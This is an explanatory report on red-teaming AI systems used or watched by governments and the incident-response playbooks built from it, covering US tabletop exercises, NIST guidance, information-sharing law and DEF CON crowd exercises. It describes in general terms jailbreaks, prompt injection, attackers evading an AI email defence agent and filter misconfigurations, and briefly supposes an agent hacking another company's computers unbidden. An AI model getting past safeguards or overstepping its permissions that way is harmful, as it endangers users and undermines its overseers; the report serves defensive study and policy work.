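# Red-teaming exercises for national AI systems and the incident-response playbooks they feed

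## What is tested, who tests it and what a response playbook is

Red-teaming an AI system means testing it by acting as an adversary or deliberately looking for ways it fails. The name comes from military planning, where a "red team" plays the enemy. An incident-response playbook is a written procedure for handling a failure that sets out who does what, whom they tell and in what order. Governments, AI developers and outside testers red-team the AI systems that states rely on or worry about, partly to get weaknesses fixed and partly to prepare the people who would handle a real failure. Fixing the weaknesses is usually easier than preparing people, because someone still has to revise the procedures after a test.

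### What counts as a national AI system

The phrase "national AI system" covers two different things. One is a system that a government or an operator of critical infrastructure, such as a power utility, runs or depends on. A recent example is America.gov, which President Trump launched on 29 September 2026 as a single place to ask about federal services in plain language. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, it runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and it should add passport renewal and Medicare enrolment later in the year.

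The other is a commercial model that a state treats as a national-security matter, whether or not any agency uses it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos is the clearest example. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted it to vetted partners, saying it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that it found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws across roughly 50 partners, and partly attributes an executive order of 2 June to alarm in Washington about such models.

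In the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't name any models or create a licensing requirement.

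The White House had finalised the voluntary framework by early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order does not provide for an unclassified summary to Congress, and that outside researchers cannot learn what the threshold is or how consistently officials apply it. A developer can still repair a flaw that it hears about in secret, but nobody outside can check that it did.

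A product can belong to both groups. Gemini and Grok, for example, are commercial models used in America.gov and elsewhere. A test that found no problems in either model would not show that the portal around it is safe.

### Who runs the tests

The organisers fall into six groups:

- Cyber agencies, such as CISA, where Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, report the first requests for penetration tests (authorised break-in attempts) on large language models.
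- AI institutes: government bodies set up to evaluate AI, among them the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Japan's AI Safety Institute and the US centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
- Defence ministries, which test what their own forces use.
- Auditors, who check a system against a standard or against its supplier's claims.
- Developers, who test their own models and decide how much access outsiders get.
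- Non-profits, such as In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology on behalf of US intelligence agencies.

Older documents use the institutes' earlier names. Britain's was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST (2025) announced in June 2025 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick planned to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The 2026 change accompanied an executive order of 29 September 2026, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints. The order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and defines the two as the same technologies.

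According to its official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the NIST centre leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with an emphasis on cyberattack, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The United States therefore has an unclassified testing track at NIST and a classified one in which the NSA makes the final decision. Only the unclassified track is likely to leave much of a public record.

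### Four activities that go by the name of exercise

In adversarial testing of a live system, testers attack the system as people actually use it, with its filters, permissions and connections to real data. This is the best way to find faults in how the parts connect, such as a chatbot that can read more of a database than its users should see. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a set of slides from In-Q-Tel, describes red-teaming as a "time-bound evaluation of risks", and testers can find only what the available time allows. A clean result does not show that the system has no faults, and a successful attack does not show how often ordinary users would run into the same problem.

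In joint measurement, two or more organisations agree on a set of tasks, run a model through them and compare the scores. According to NIST's news list, the British and American AI Safety Institutes, as they were then called, ran a joint test of this kind before one model's release. Such tests can show that a model is better than its predecessor at a dangerous task, and other laboratories can repeat them. The scores need careful interpretation. NIST AI 800-3 argues that evaluators get more valid results if they state the statistical model they use in their analysis. A score for the model alone also gives an agency almost no information about the portal it has built on top of that model.

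In crowd testing, many people, often members of the public, try to make a system misbehave within a fixed period and under set rules. Its strength is that participants bring languages, work experience and unusual ideas that a small expert team lacks. But they choose what to try, so the share of attempts that succeed is a poor guide to how often the system fails in ordinary use. Somebody also has to sort through many submissions, many of them duplicates, before anyone can act on them.

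In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their response to a scripted incident without attacking any system, while a facilitator gives them new information ("injects") that advances the story. In-Q-Tel's version takes 60 minutes. In one scenario Brennen describes, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector just as officials are relying on it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. Participants can't discover technical flaws this way, because the script supplies them, but they can find out that two agencies each expect the other to make the phone call, or that nobody in the room has the authority to switch a system off.

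Technical findings are about the system, so someone has to work out what they would mean for the people on duty. Tabletop findings don't need this step because they are already about the playbook.

Spring and Bawa, writing for CISA, think AI red-teaming requires very little that is new. They define it as third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security, which excludes the developers' own red teams that common usage includes. They place it within testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), which software engineers have used for more than four decades. They also argue that other software shares three traits that supposedly set AI apart. It can endanger people, as the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine did in the 1980s, when software flaws led to several deaths. It may have to cope with unexpected situations, as automatic braking does. It can also behave unpredictably, as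 in 2021, when changing a byte or so in the input to the web server NGINX could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

This argument is persuasive about process but less so about repair. If a chatbot is software, a finding about it belongs in the same queue as every other software flaw, with an owner and a deadline, and an agency doesn't need to set up a separate bureaucracy. The Therac-25's fault was hard to locate, but it was in code that engineers could rewrite, and a language model may have no equivalent line of code. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon University, lists the difficulty of working out why a system did what it visibly did among the open problems. Spring and Bawa allow for some adaptation at the technical level, and most of it will probably have to be in how flaws are repaired.

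### From a test to a changed procedure

A finding is a weakness, failure or gap in procedure that an exercise records. It can make a difference in the next incident only if someone runs the test, someone writes the finding down, someone who can fix the problem accepts responsibility for it, someone notifies the people who ought to know, and someone changes the playbook.

In an invented case, a benefits agency runs a chatbot that answers questions and looks up the status of claims. An outside tester notices that in some long conversations the chatbot gives one claimant details from another claimant's file. She records the finding in a flaw report, a structured document that states what the system did, under what conditions, in how many of fifty tries, and how much harm it could do. The model's supplier replies that the model only repeated what the agency's software gave it. After a week of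 emails, the agency's IT team, which had connected the chatbot to the claims database, agrees that the fault is its own and fixes it. The agency finds in the logs that the same thing has already happened to two real people, so it tells them and the privacy regulator.

The agency also revises its playbook, because repairing one flaw does not prepare it for the next. The old entry for a data leak reads "take the affected server offline", but the chatbot runs on the supplier's servers, which the agency cannot take offline. The chatbot is also the only way to ask about an urgent payment at night. Under the new entry, the duty officer cuts the chatbot's access to the claims database, leaves general answers running, saves the conversation logs before the supplier's system deletes them, and calls a named person at the supplier.

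### The response cycle in SP 800-61

Most US guidance on incidents goes back to NIST Special Publication 800-61. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current version, revision 3. It uses the definition of an incident from a 2014 statute, which covers any occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system, as well as violations of law, security policy or acceptable-use policy.

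The previous revision, from 2012, presented incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, which fed back into preparation. Nelson and colleagues explain that this suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and teams usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and teams cannot wait until it ends to apply what they learn. Revision 3 replaces the cycle with the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover the ongoing work that makes incidents fewer and less severe, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. A category called Improvement sits between the two groups and covers lessons from all six functions, which can be added at any time.

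Red-teaming contributes to the improvement part of incident response. Nelson and colleagues rate improvements identified "from security tests and exercises", including those run with suppliers, as high priority, their label for core incident-response activities. For a government chatbot that runs on another organisation's model, the exercises with suppliers matter most.

Revision 3 contains little instruction on what to do during an incident. It says the details now change too often and differ too much between organisations for any single static publication to hold them. A playbook gives people "actionable steps or tasks" for a particular scenario, and revision 3 describes the format as easier to use than other ways of writing procedures down. It suggests writing playbooks for the most common types of incident and a few processes that an organisation may need in a hurry, rather than for every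 eventuality. It also suggests testing the procedures from time to time to see whether they are still accurate. An organisation's policy should already name the roles that may disconnect or shut down a system, and the playbook sets the step at which they make that decision.

NIST's guidelines apply to national security systems only if the officials responsible for those systems approve. They are voluntary for private organisations, including developers of frontier models.

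### Two categories of AI incident

On 14 May 2026 NIST held a workshop on whether this guidance is enough for AI. In the speakers' abstracts that NIST (2026) published, Robert Saul, who runs Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, called the framework proven but argued that each phase needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model, a training pipeline or an autonomous agent. (He was still describing the four-phase ring, a year after NIST had retired it.)

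At the same workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed sorting AI incidents into two categories. In an *AI cybersecurity incident*, someone compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system itself. They took this working definition from the JCDC playbook, which came out of US tabletop exercises in 2024. Their examples include prompt injection (input written to make a model depart from its instructions), model theft, poisoned training data and supply chain tampering.

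An *AI-induced incident* is one in which harm comes from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system. Examples of misuse include a state running hacking operations through several accounts with an AI provider. Examples of malfunction include hallucinated answers, a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions, and an operational failure in critical infrastructure.

AI-induced incidents may well be the more common kind. Brennen reports an analysis of 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. The figure is weak evidence about the rate today because the sample came from public media reports and ends before chatbots were in wide use, and victims of attacks have reasons to keep quiet. Still, response plans that begin by looking for an intruder are poorly suited to most of the incidents in the sample.

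A playbook for stolen data is written on the assumption that an intruder got in, that the team can find and close the way in, that a clean backup will put things right, and that the people to notify are those whose data was taken. Suppose instead that a benefits agency's chatbot has wrongly told several hundred people that they do not qualify. There is no intruder to find, the logs show a system working normally, and restoring the backup restores the same wrong answers. No data was taken, so the playbook gives the agency no one to notify, but it needs to reach claimants who gave up and may have left no name. The remedy is to reopen their claims, which the security team has no power to do.

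The same playbook also fails for misuse, but in a different way. The provider's system is undamaged, the victim often has no connection to the provider, and a standing instruction to inform affected customers could alert the culprit. The statutory definition in revision 3 can be read to cover misuse because it includes breaches of acceptable-use policy, but it would be hard to apply to a wrong answer that nobody intended.

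Even deciding to switch off an AI system is harder. Brennen notes that it can take weeks to understand why a system failed, and she recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, so that it is already clear what to do with the system in the meantime. Japan AISI argues in its own incident-response framework that guidance such as SP 800-61 does not deal adequately with decisions whose reasons nobody can observe, and that a team that cannot tell how far the damage extends may suspend far more than it needs to. This is a serious problem for a benefits office, because the suspension itself harms people.

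Raunak and Cihon announced two workstreams to match the categories, one to update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI and one to write recommendations for misuse and malfunction. This division is already hard to apply to AI agents, which use tools and take actions to pursue a goal. If an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to, the victim has an ordinary cybersecurity incident and the agent's developer has a malfunction. NIST addressed this situation in October 2026 in its guidance NIST IR 8621.

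## The US tabletop exercises of 2024 and the playbook they produced

In 2024 the US government and private companies held their first two joint tabletop exercises on responding to an attack on an AI system. CISA drew on both for its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published on 14 January 2025. It is hard to tell which parts of the playbook resulted from the exercises.

CISA ran both exercises through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with companies to plan for and respond to cyberattacks. A group within the partnership, JCDC.AI, works with AI providers, sellers of AI security products and operators of critical infrastructure. AI was a new subject, but the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, had been running national cyber exercises such as Cyber Storm since 2006.

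### The Reston exercise

More than 50 AI specialists met for four hours on 13 June 2024 at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. CISA's press release the next day named thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palantir, and five government bodies: the FBI, the NSA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Defense and Justice departments. It named no bank, hospital or utility, though it also mentioned some unnamed technology firms. Most participants seem to have built AI systems, sold protection for them or investigated crimes, and few seem to have been responsible for keeping a service such as a water plant running after an AI system failed.

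Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) describes the exercise's scenario, in which hackers get around an AI defence agent that an organisation has customised for its own email system. The customised agent is a good choice of target because, unlike with an ordinary spam filter, it is unclear who else is exposed. The attackers may have found a weakness in the underlying model, which would expose every other customer of that model, or one in the organisation's own changes, which would affect nobody else. The organisation has to work out which before it knows whom to warn, and it may need the supplier's help to do so.

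The organisers split the scenario into three modules. The companies worked on the incident in the first two, and a group of government participants joined them only in the third. Real incidents follow roughly the same order. A company notices something odd, argues about what it is and starts containing it, often well before any federal agency hears of it. Officials who arrive late need a short account of what happened, what the company has tried and what it wants from them. Keeping the government group out of the first two modules let the exercise test whether the companies could give such an account.

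CISA published the scenario document, with the injects, discussion questions and desired outcomes for the three modules. *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, a notice from WaterISAC, the American water sector's information-sharing centre, encouraged members to consider using the document in their own exercises.

CISA's page for the series, *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, lists the wider aims. The organisers wanted to see how companies respond to an incident that unfolds in several stages, and where government and industry response plans needed improvement. They also wanted to learn what information federal, industry and foreign participants could usefully share, and what each of them needed. Presumably the opening modules covered the companies' own procedures and the last covered their dealings with the government.

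CISA also hoped to capture information "beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents", but the playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident fairly conventionally, in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The Reston scenario fits this definition, though not neatly, because attackers who get a message past the email agent have not necessarily stolen the model, altered it or taken it offline. Most security teams would probably call this a loss of integrity, since nobody can trust the agent's decisions any more. If the agent started deleting a hospital's appointment letters with no attacker involved, the failure would be at least as bad, but the definition would probably not cover it.

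CISA has said little about the findings of the Reston exercise. Its page for the series has the scenario document but no after-action report. In the press release, ten companies praise collaboration, but none mentions a gap that the exercise exposed.

### What two participants wrote afterwards

One of Cisco's participants wrote on the company's security blog that government and industry have to trust each other before an incident and need quick, secure ways to exchange information. The participant also advised organisations to run exercises regularly and keep revising their playbooks, and expressed worry about the AI supply chain, because attackers increasingly target the open-source models and software libraries that many companies build on.

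This is all sensible, but apart from the supply chain it could have come from any cyber exercise of the past twenty years. The post doesn't describe anyone failing to get information they needed.

Lucas's post *Thoughts* is more useful. Lucas, a participant who works in AI security, thought that CISA ran the exercise very well and should hold more of them, and he supported JCDC.AI from early on. But he considers "information sharing" too broad a problem to solve. There are many kinds of information and many relationships between senders and recipients, and a rule that suits one pair may be wrong for another. He would start by asking what each organisation lacks. The channels may already exist, with companies not using them because the risks of sharing look larger than the benefits.

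The membership of a body like the JCDC makes this worse. A company that reports a weakness there may be telling its customers, suppliers and competitors at once. Government agencies also differ. The Justice and Defense Departments, for example, have different missions, powers and data, and agencies sometimes have trouble sharing with each other. Lucas suggests much more detailed rules about who receives what and what the sender removes first, although he concedes that one has to start somewhere. He could imagine situations in which he would contact any one of the participating organisations, but found it hard to define a protocol for telling all of them.

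He also doubts whether an AI security incident differs much from any other kind. He sees AI as a technique that hospitals, banks and security teams will all use, and his first impression was that those fields can adapt their existing procedures. Spring and Bawa make a similar argument about red-teaming in their piece for CISA. The Reston scenario gives some support to this view, because most of the work in it (containing the intrusion, finding out what the attackers reached, calling the right people) would be the same if the email filter had contained no AI. But it does not settle the matter, because the organisers chose a scenario with an attacker, which is the kind of incident existing procedures handle best.

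### A draft on the table

Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, hosted the second exercise later in 2024. CISA brought in critical-infrastructure organisations that were building AI into their operations, a group missing from the Reston list, and had them and the AI companies try out a draft of the playbook. According to CISA's announcement of the finished playbook, about 150 specialists from government, industry and foreign partners took part across the two exercises, so the second was probably larger. CISA's page for the series has no scenario document for the second exercise.

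In June, Washington Technology reported that CISA would publish the playbook first and test it afterwards. CISA instead tested a draft, which is the better order because participants can still get the text changed. However, this left the published version without the test that the agency had originally planned.

CISA also changed the playbook's title. In June 2024 it promised an "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook" to help government, industry and foreign partners coordinate their response to incidents. It published an "AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook", whose main purpose is to guide organisations in sharing information voluntarily. The new title may just be tidier wording, but the purpose does look narrower, because sharing information is only one part of a response. The playbook does not tell operators when to switch off a compromised model.

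CISA says that the exercises' scenarios helped to refine the playbook, and there is no reason to doubt it. The playbook's attention to organisations that adopt AI, as well as those that build it, fits the list of participants at the Scale AI exercise. But information sharing was among the organisers' aims before the exercises began, so the playbook's emphasis on it did not originate there. The marking system and legal protections that the playbook uses are also much older than either exercise. To trace the exercises' influence more specifically, an outsider would need the draft and the participants' comments on it, and CISA's page for the series includes neither.

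### What an organisation can share, and who may see it

According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), the playbook is for AI providers, developers and adopters who want to share AI-related cybersecurity information with the agency and its partners through the JCDC. The playbook also sets out categories of information that critical-infrastructure organisations outside the partnership can use.

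The information can concern an incident or a vulnerability, so an organisation need not wait until somebody has exploited a weakness before sharing it. For the invented benefits chatbot that showed one claimant details from another's file, a useful report to CISA would cover which model and connecting software the agency used, what the chatbot revealed and how often, whether anyone had exploited the flaw, and what the agency had done so far. Other agencies with the same connecting software could then check their own systems.

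They could do so only if CISA were free to tell them, and here the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) comes in. It is a set of labels with which the sender of a piece of information says how far it may travel. Security teams around the world use it, and an international association of such teams, FIRST, maintains it. The current version has five labels:

- TLP:RED: only the individual recipients may see the information.
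- TLP:AMBER+STRICT: recipients may pass it on within their own organisation, to people who need it.
- TLP:AMBER: recipients may also pass it to their organisation's clients, again where they need it.
- TLP:GREEN: recipients may share it within their wider community, such as other security teams, but not publicly.
- TLP:CLEAR: anyone may see it. CISA's own fact sheet has this label.

If the benefits agency marked its report TLP:RED, the officials who received it could advise the agency but could not warn anyone else without its permission. TLP:GREEN would let the warning spread, but someone might exploit the flaw before it is fixed. A sender might reasonably start with a strict label and relax it after the repair.

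The labels partly address Lucas's complaint, because a sender can choose a different one for each report. But he was worried about who would receive a report, and the labels specify only how widely it can be shared. A label that lets information reach "the community" does not by itself keep it from a competitor in that community. To prevent that, the sender needs a separate agreement or has to remove the sensitive details first.

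CISA says that the playbook explains the actions the agency "may take" after it receives information, which commits it to very little. The main public benefit of such reports is that an agency with many of them can notice a campaign that no single victim would recognise. Tatyana Bolton, who runs an industry coalition for the security of industrial control systems, makes this point in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) and adds that CISA and the FBI can then warn other potential victims.

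Everything under the playbook is voluntary, so an organisation can decline to report without breaking any rule. A company with a legal duty to notify an authority must still do so by that authority's deadline, whatever it has told the JCDC.

### The law behind the sharing

TLP is a convention, so someone who ignores a label loses others' trust but does not necessarily break a law. Companies get their legal protection from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. People in Washington usually call it "CISA 2015", which is easy to confuse with CISA, the agency created in 2018.

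The Act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators", such as signs of an attack or descriptions of a vulnerability, and "defensive measures" against them. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. A company that follows the rules can't be held liable for sharing. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) quotes Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State, who says the Act also provides an exemption from antitrust concerns, which matters when competitors share information, and bars the use of shared data for regulatory enforcement. The Act also exempts the material from freedom-of-information requests.

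These protections answer part of Lucas's point about risk, because a model supplier is more likely to admit to a weakness if the admission can't be used against it by a litigant or a regulator. But the Act covers cybersecurity threats, which Congress defined in terms of unauthorised efforts to harm systems or information. A way of tricking a chatbot into revealing files probably qualifies, but a chatbot that gives claimants wrong advice because its model is unreliable probably doesn't. A supplier that told its competitors about the second problem could not count on the Act's protection. The playbook's definition has much the same gap.

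The Act was also due to last only ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025, just as a government shutdown began. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It then lapsed again for a few days. The renewal Trump signed on 3 February applied retroactively from the original expiry date (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). This protected companies that had kept sharing information during the gaps, although their lawyers could not have known then that it would. In September 2026 Congress extended the Act again, to 11 December.

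Industry and the White House both want a longer renewal. Thirty-five business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November to support Section 1706 of the House's annual defence bill, which would renew the Act through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the section would also add a legal definition of AI, update the procedures for sharing and address AI that organisations use purely for cybersecurity, such as the Reston email agent.

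The obstacles are mostly political. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a long renewal because he wants it to address his concerns about free speech. The Senate's own defence bill has been stalled since July, when a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46. The midterm elections then hurt the bill's chances, and it faces "an uncertain and politically complicated future", according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

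It isn't clear how much harm the lapses have done. In January Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) judged that the autumn 2025 lapse had only a limited effect on sharing. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs, another of the security executives Alger quotes, says some organisations stopped sharing altogether until the protections returned. He doesn't name any, and both accounts could be true if those organisations were few or small. The threat of another lapse may do more damage than the lapses themselves, because a company deciding whether to join a sharing scheme has to think about the next few years, and since 2025 Congress has renewed the protections for only a few months at a time.

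### The playbook since 2025

CISA published the playbook six days before the Biden administration left office. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, promised regular updates, and the agency called the playbook a living document. It is unclear whether any update has followed.

The clearest sign of the playbook's use in 2026 is at NIST, where Raunak and Cihon's work on attacks against AI systems starts from the playbook's definition. This kind of influence tends to last, because response teams use the definition to help decide which incidents to prepare for. Companies may also have been sending CISA the reports the playbook suggests, but outsiders would not necessarily know, since organisations that voluntarily report a weakness seldom want publicity.

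In July 2026 CISA also set up ANCHOR-CI, a framework of four types of council through which critical infrastructure operators advise the Department of Homeland Security and exchange information with it. Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, reports that it will run for two years at first. Because ANCHOR-CI is advisory, it doesn't obviously replace the JCDC, which handles live threats.

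The Treasury's Gold Eagle is closer to what the playbook covers. It is a clearinghouse where industry, infrastructure operators and federal agencies find and patch software vulnerabilities quickly, and the government created it in response to the capabilities of new AI models. In a July letter quoted by Federal News Network, industry associations said the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle depends on the 2015 Act. If so, another lapse of the Act would weaken Gold Eagle as well as the older channel. A company that discovers a serious flaw in an AI product now also has to decide whether to report it to the Treasury, the JCDC or both.

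The JCDC's future is unclear. In October 2026 CISA released a strategy, CISA 2030, in which it promises to modernise exercises, improve joint planning with industry and coordinate nationally on securing new technologies, among them "superintelligence". Help Net Security's summary, *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical* (2026), mentions neither the JCDC nor the playbook, though a short news summary could easily leave them out. CISA is to begin reviewing its core services within 60 days of the strategy's release and submit an implementation plan within 180.

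## Crowd exercises at DEF CON, in Singapore, in US military medicine and in China

Crowd exercises test the models themselves, whereas the US tabletop exercises of 2024 tested only procedures. A crowd exercise can produce thousands of claimed flaws, and the totals reported in the news depend heavily on how the organisers judge those claims. A figure such as "800 vulnerabilities" or "1,335 successful exploits" therefore means little unless readers know what the organisers counted as a vulnerability or an exploit.

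### DEF CON in 2023

DEF CON is a large hacking conference held every August in Las Vegas. In 2023, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence held what the White House (2023) called the first public red-teaming of large language models there. The Biden administration had announced the event in May, and its Office of Science and Technology Policy helped design it. Thousands of people took part, including students from 16 community colleges.

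The DEF CON exercise involved 2,244 testers and models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, according to the organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire). Scale AI, which later hosted CISA's second tabletop exercise, built the testing platform. Participants chose from a board of challenges about false information, privacy and harm to society, and scored points by getting a model to misbehave. *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (Crouse, 2023) reported that the organisers shared the data with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus. These bodies could use the data to make policy but could not repair the models themselves.

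### What counted as a flaw in 2024

The next year's exercise, Generative Red Team 2, was smaller and much stricter. CSET (2024), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called it "less flashy and more procedural". Participants tested a single target, the Open Language Model (OLMo) from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, paired with WildGuard, a model that screens requests and answers for harmful content.

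McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, several of whom helped to run OLMo's safety programme, give the fullest account in *To Err is AI* (2024). Over two days 495 participants submitted 200 flaw reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety-science organisation, judged the reports on site.

The panel was looking for flaws that are harder to prove than ordinary software vulnerabilities. A security researcher can usually prove a software vulnerability with one working example, because the same input will have the same effect tomorrow. A language model's answers vary, and some will be bad even when the model performs as its makers expect. Suppose a developer states that its filter misses 2% of harmful requests. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of getting at least one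 through, so a single success is consistent with the stated rate. If 20 of the 100 get through, the stated rate is almost certainly wrong.

McGregor and colleagues call that second result a flaw, which they define as behaviour outside the intent and scope that the developer has set for the model. They gave participants a rubric with three tests. The problem had to be important (significance), the data had to support the claim (evidence), and the behaviour had to contradict the model's documentation (consistency).

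The third test works only if the documentation contains claims that someone can contradict. The organisers therefore wrote a new model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and performance, and deliberately claimed too much in it. They wrote that OLMo supported all the common uses of a language model and that WildGuard prevented the harmful ones. They opened the event by jokingly telling the hackers that they would find no flaws.

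This works well for a contest, but as a general standard it makes a developer that promises little hard to fault. A vague model card would have protected OLMo from most of the 200 reports. A public body that wants to use flaw reports would benefit from settling what its supplier claims before inviting anyone to test those claims.

The evidence test depended on software that logged every prompt and answer, so a tester could not submit ten model failures and omit the 500 attempts that produced none. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments did not match their own data.

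### Where the panel struggled

Each report made a small scientific argument, so judging 200 of them was like refereeing 200 short papers in a weekend. The panel reviewed in stages and read a report in full only if it passed quicker checks. It sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they showed only one example of a well-known weakness.

Some of the hackers were annoyed because they were used to being paid for single examples. During the first day the panel added a $50 prize for an interesting single prompt, alongside the $500 prize for a systematic failure. Participants promptly began to mass-produce jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request to get it past the safeguards) for the $50 prize, and by the end of the day the panel had made jailbreaks ineligible for it.

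McGregor and colleagues follow one participant, a security engineer, through these changes. He was frustrated by the panel's first refusals, kept going because of the $50 tier, and was frustrated again when that tier closed to jailbreaks. After several conversations with the panel, he learned to show that a failure was general. He earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid out, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the small prizes, and they recommend that developers reward single examples within limits.

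Submissions were also hard to judge because whether an answer is harmful can depend on why the user wants it, or on the country. Some religious images, for example, are taboo in one place and celebrated in another. Some reports required specialist knowledge. The panel could consult legal experts and look up whether a chemical was dangerous, but the authors suspect that the panel coped partly because the hackers all had similar interests. Most submissions were about getting past the filter. Nurses, teachers and benefits claimants would presumably have submitted a much wider range of reports.

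The organisers had also planned the whole event in three months and combined four pieces of software to run it. Testers could not label each answer as safe or unsafe, so they had to explain their judgements in free text, and the automatic scoring tools caused more confusion than they removed. The panel in effect became a help desk. According to the paper, the event would have failed without people in the room to sort out problems as they arose, which is discouraging for any agency that hopes to run a similar exercise through a web form.

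While processing reports, the panel noticed that the organisers had set up WildGuard more permissively than intended. When WildGuard detected a problem, it passed the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, instead of substituting a guaranteed refusal. Many of the reports directly or indirectly reflected this setup, which the testers could not have known about. The authors conclude that developers should document how the complete system performs, because figures for the model alone miss faults of this kind.

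### What changed at DEF CON, and what the authors want

In the clearest example of a repair, another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the model card could be read as supporting legal advice. The researcher showed that OLMo gave such advice freely and sometimes invented the content. The panel changed the card during the event to exclude legal advice.

McGregor and colleagues connect this to two incidents in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had made up, and argue that the new wording substantially reduces the chance of a repeat by responsible users. That seems optimistic, because OLMo itself had not changed and a lawyer in a hurry is unlikely to read a model card. The Allen Institute had also already disclaimed legal advice in a separate document that the testers were not shown, so the change mainly made its two documents consistent. Still, an identifiable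 person asked for the correction and an identifiable group made it within the weekend, which is rare in exercises of this kind.

The authors' proposals follow from what went wrong:

- Developers should build their reporting programmes around systematic failures to match the documentation, with a reputation system that filters out people who repeatedly send in poor reports.
- Testers need templates, a way to label outputs, better tools for running many prompts, and a public record of accepted reports. The model for the last is the US National Vulnerability Database, where anyone can look up known software flaws.
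- Developers should list the uses that they have evidence for, and treat unlisted uses as unsupported. At present they tend to advertise a general-purpose model and exclude particular uses after something has gone wrong. The authors expect the best answer to combine the two.
- A developer that can't judge reports about some use, such as medical advice, should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it.
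- Legislators or companies should give independent testers legal protection, even where a developer has no reporting programme.

The fourth proposal is the most demanding. A government department that offers a chatbot for tax questions would need somebody who can tell when a tax answer is wrong and has time to read complaints. Departments employ such people, but usually not in the team that runs the chatbot.

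### Singapore's test of cultural bias

In Singapore, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that promotes and regulates the country's digital industry, worked with Humane Intelligence and partner institutes in nine Asian countries to look for cultural stereotypes in language models. Reasonable people disagree about what counts as a failure in this area, whereas everyone at DEF CON could at least agree that the filter was supposed to block harmful requests.

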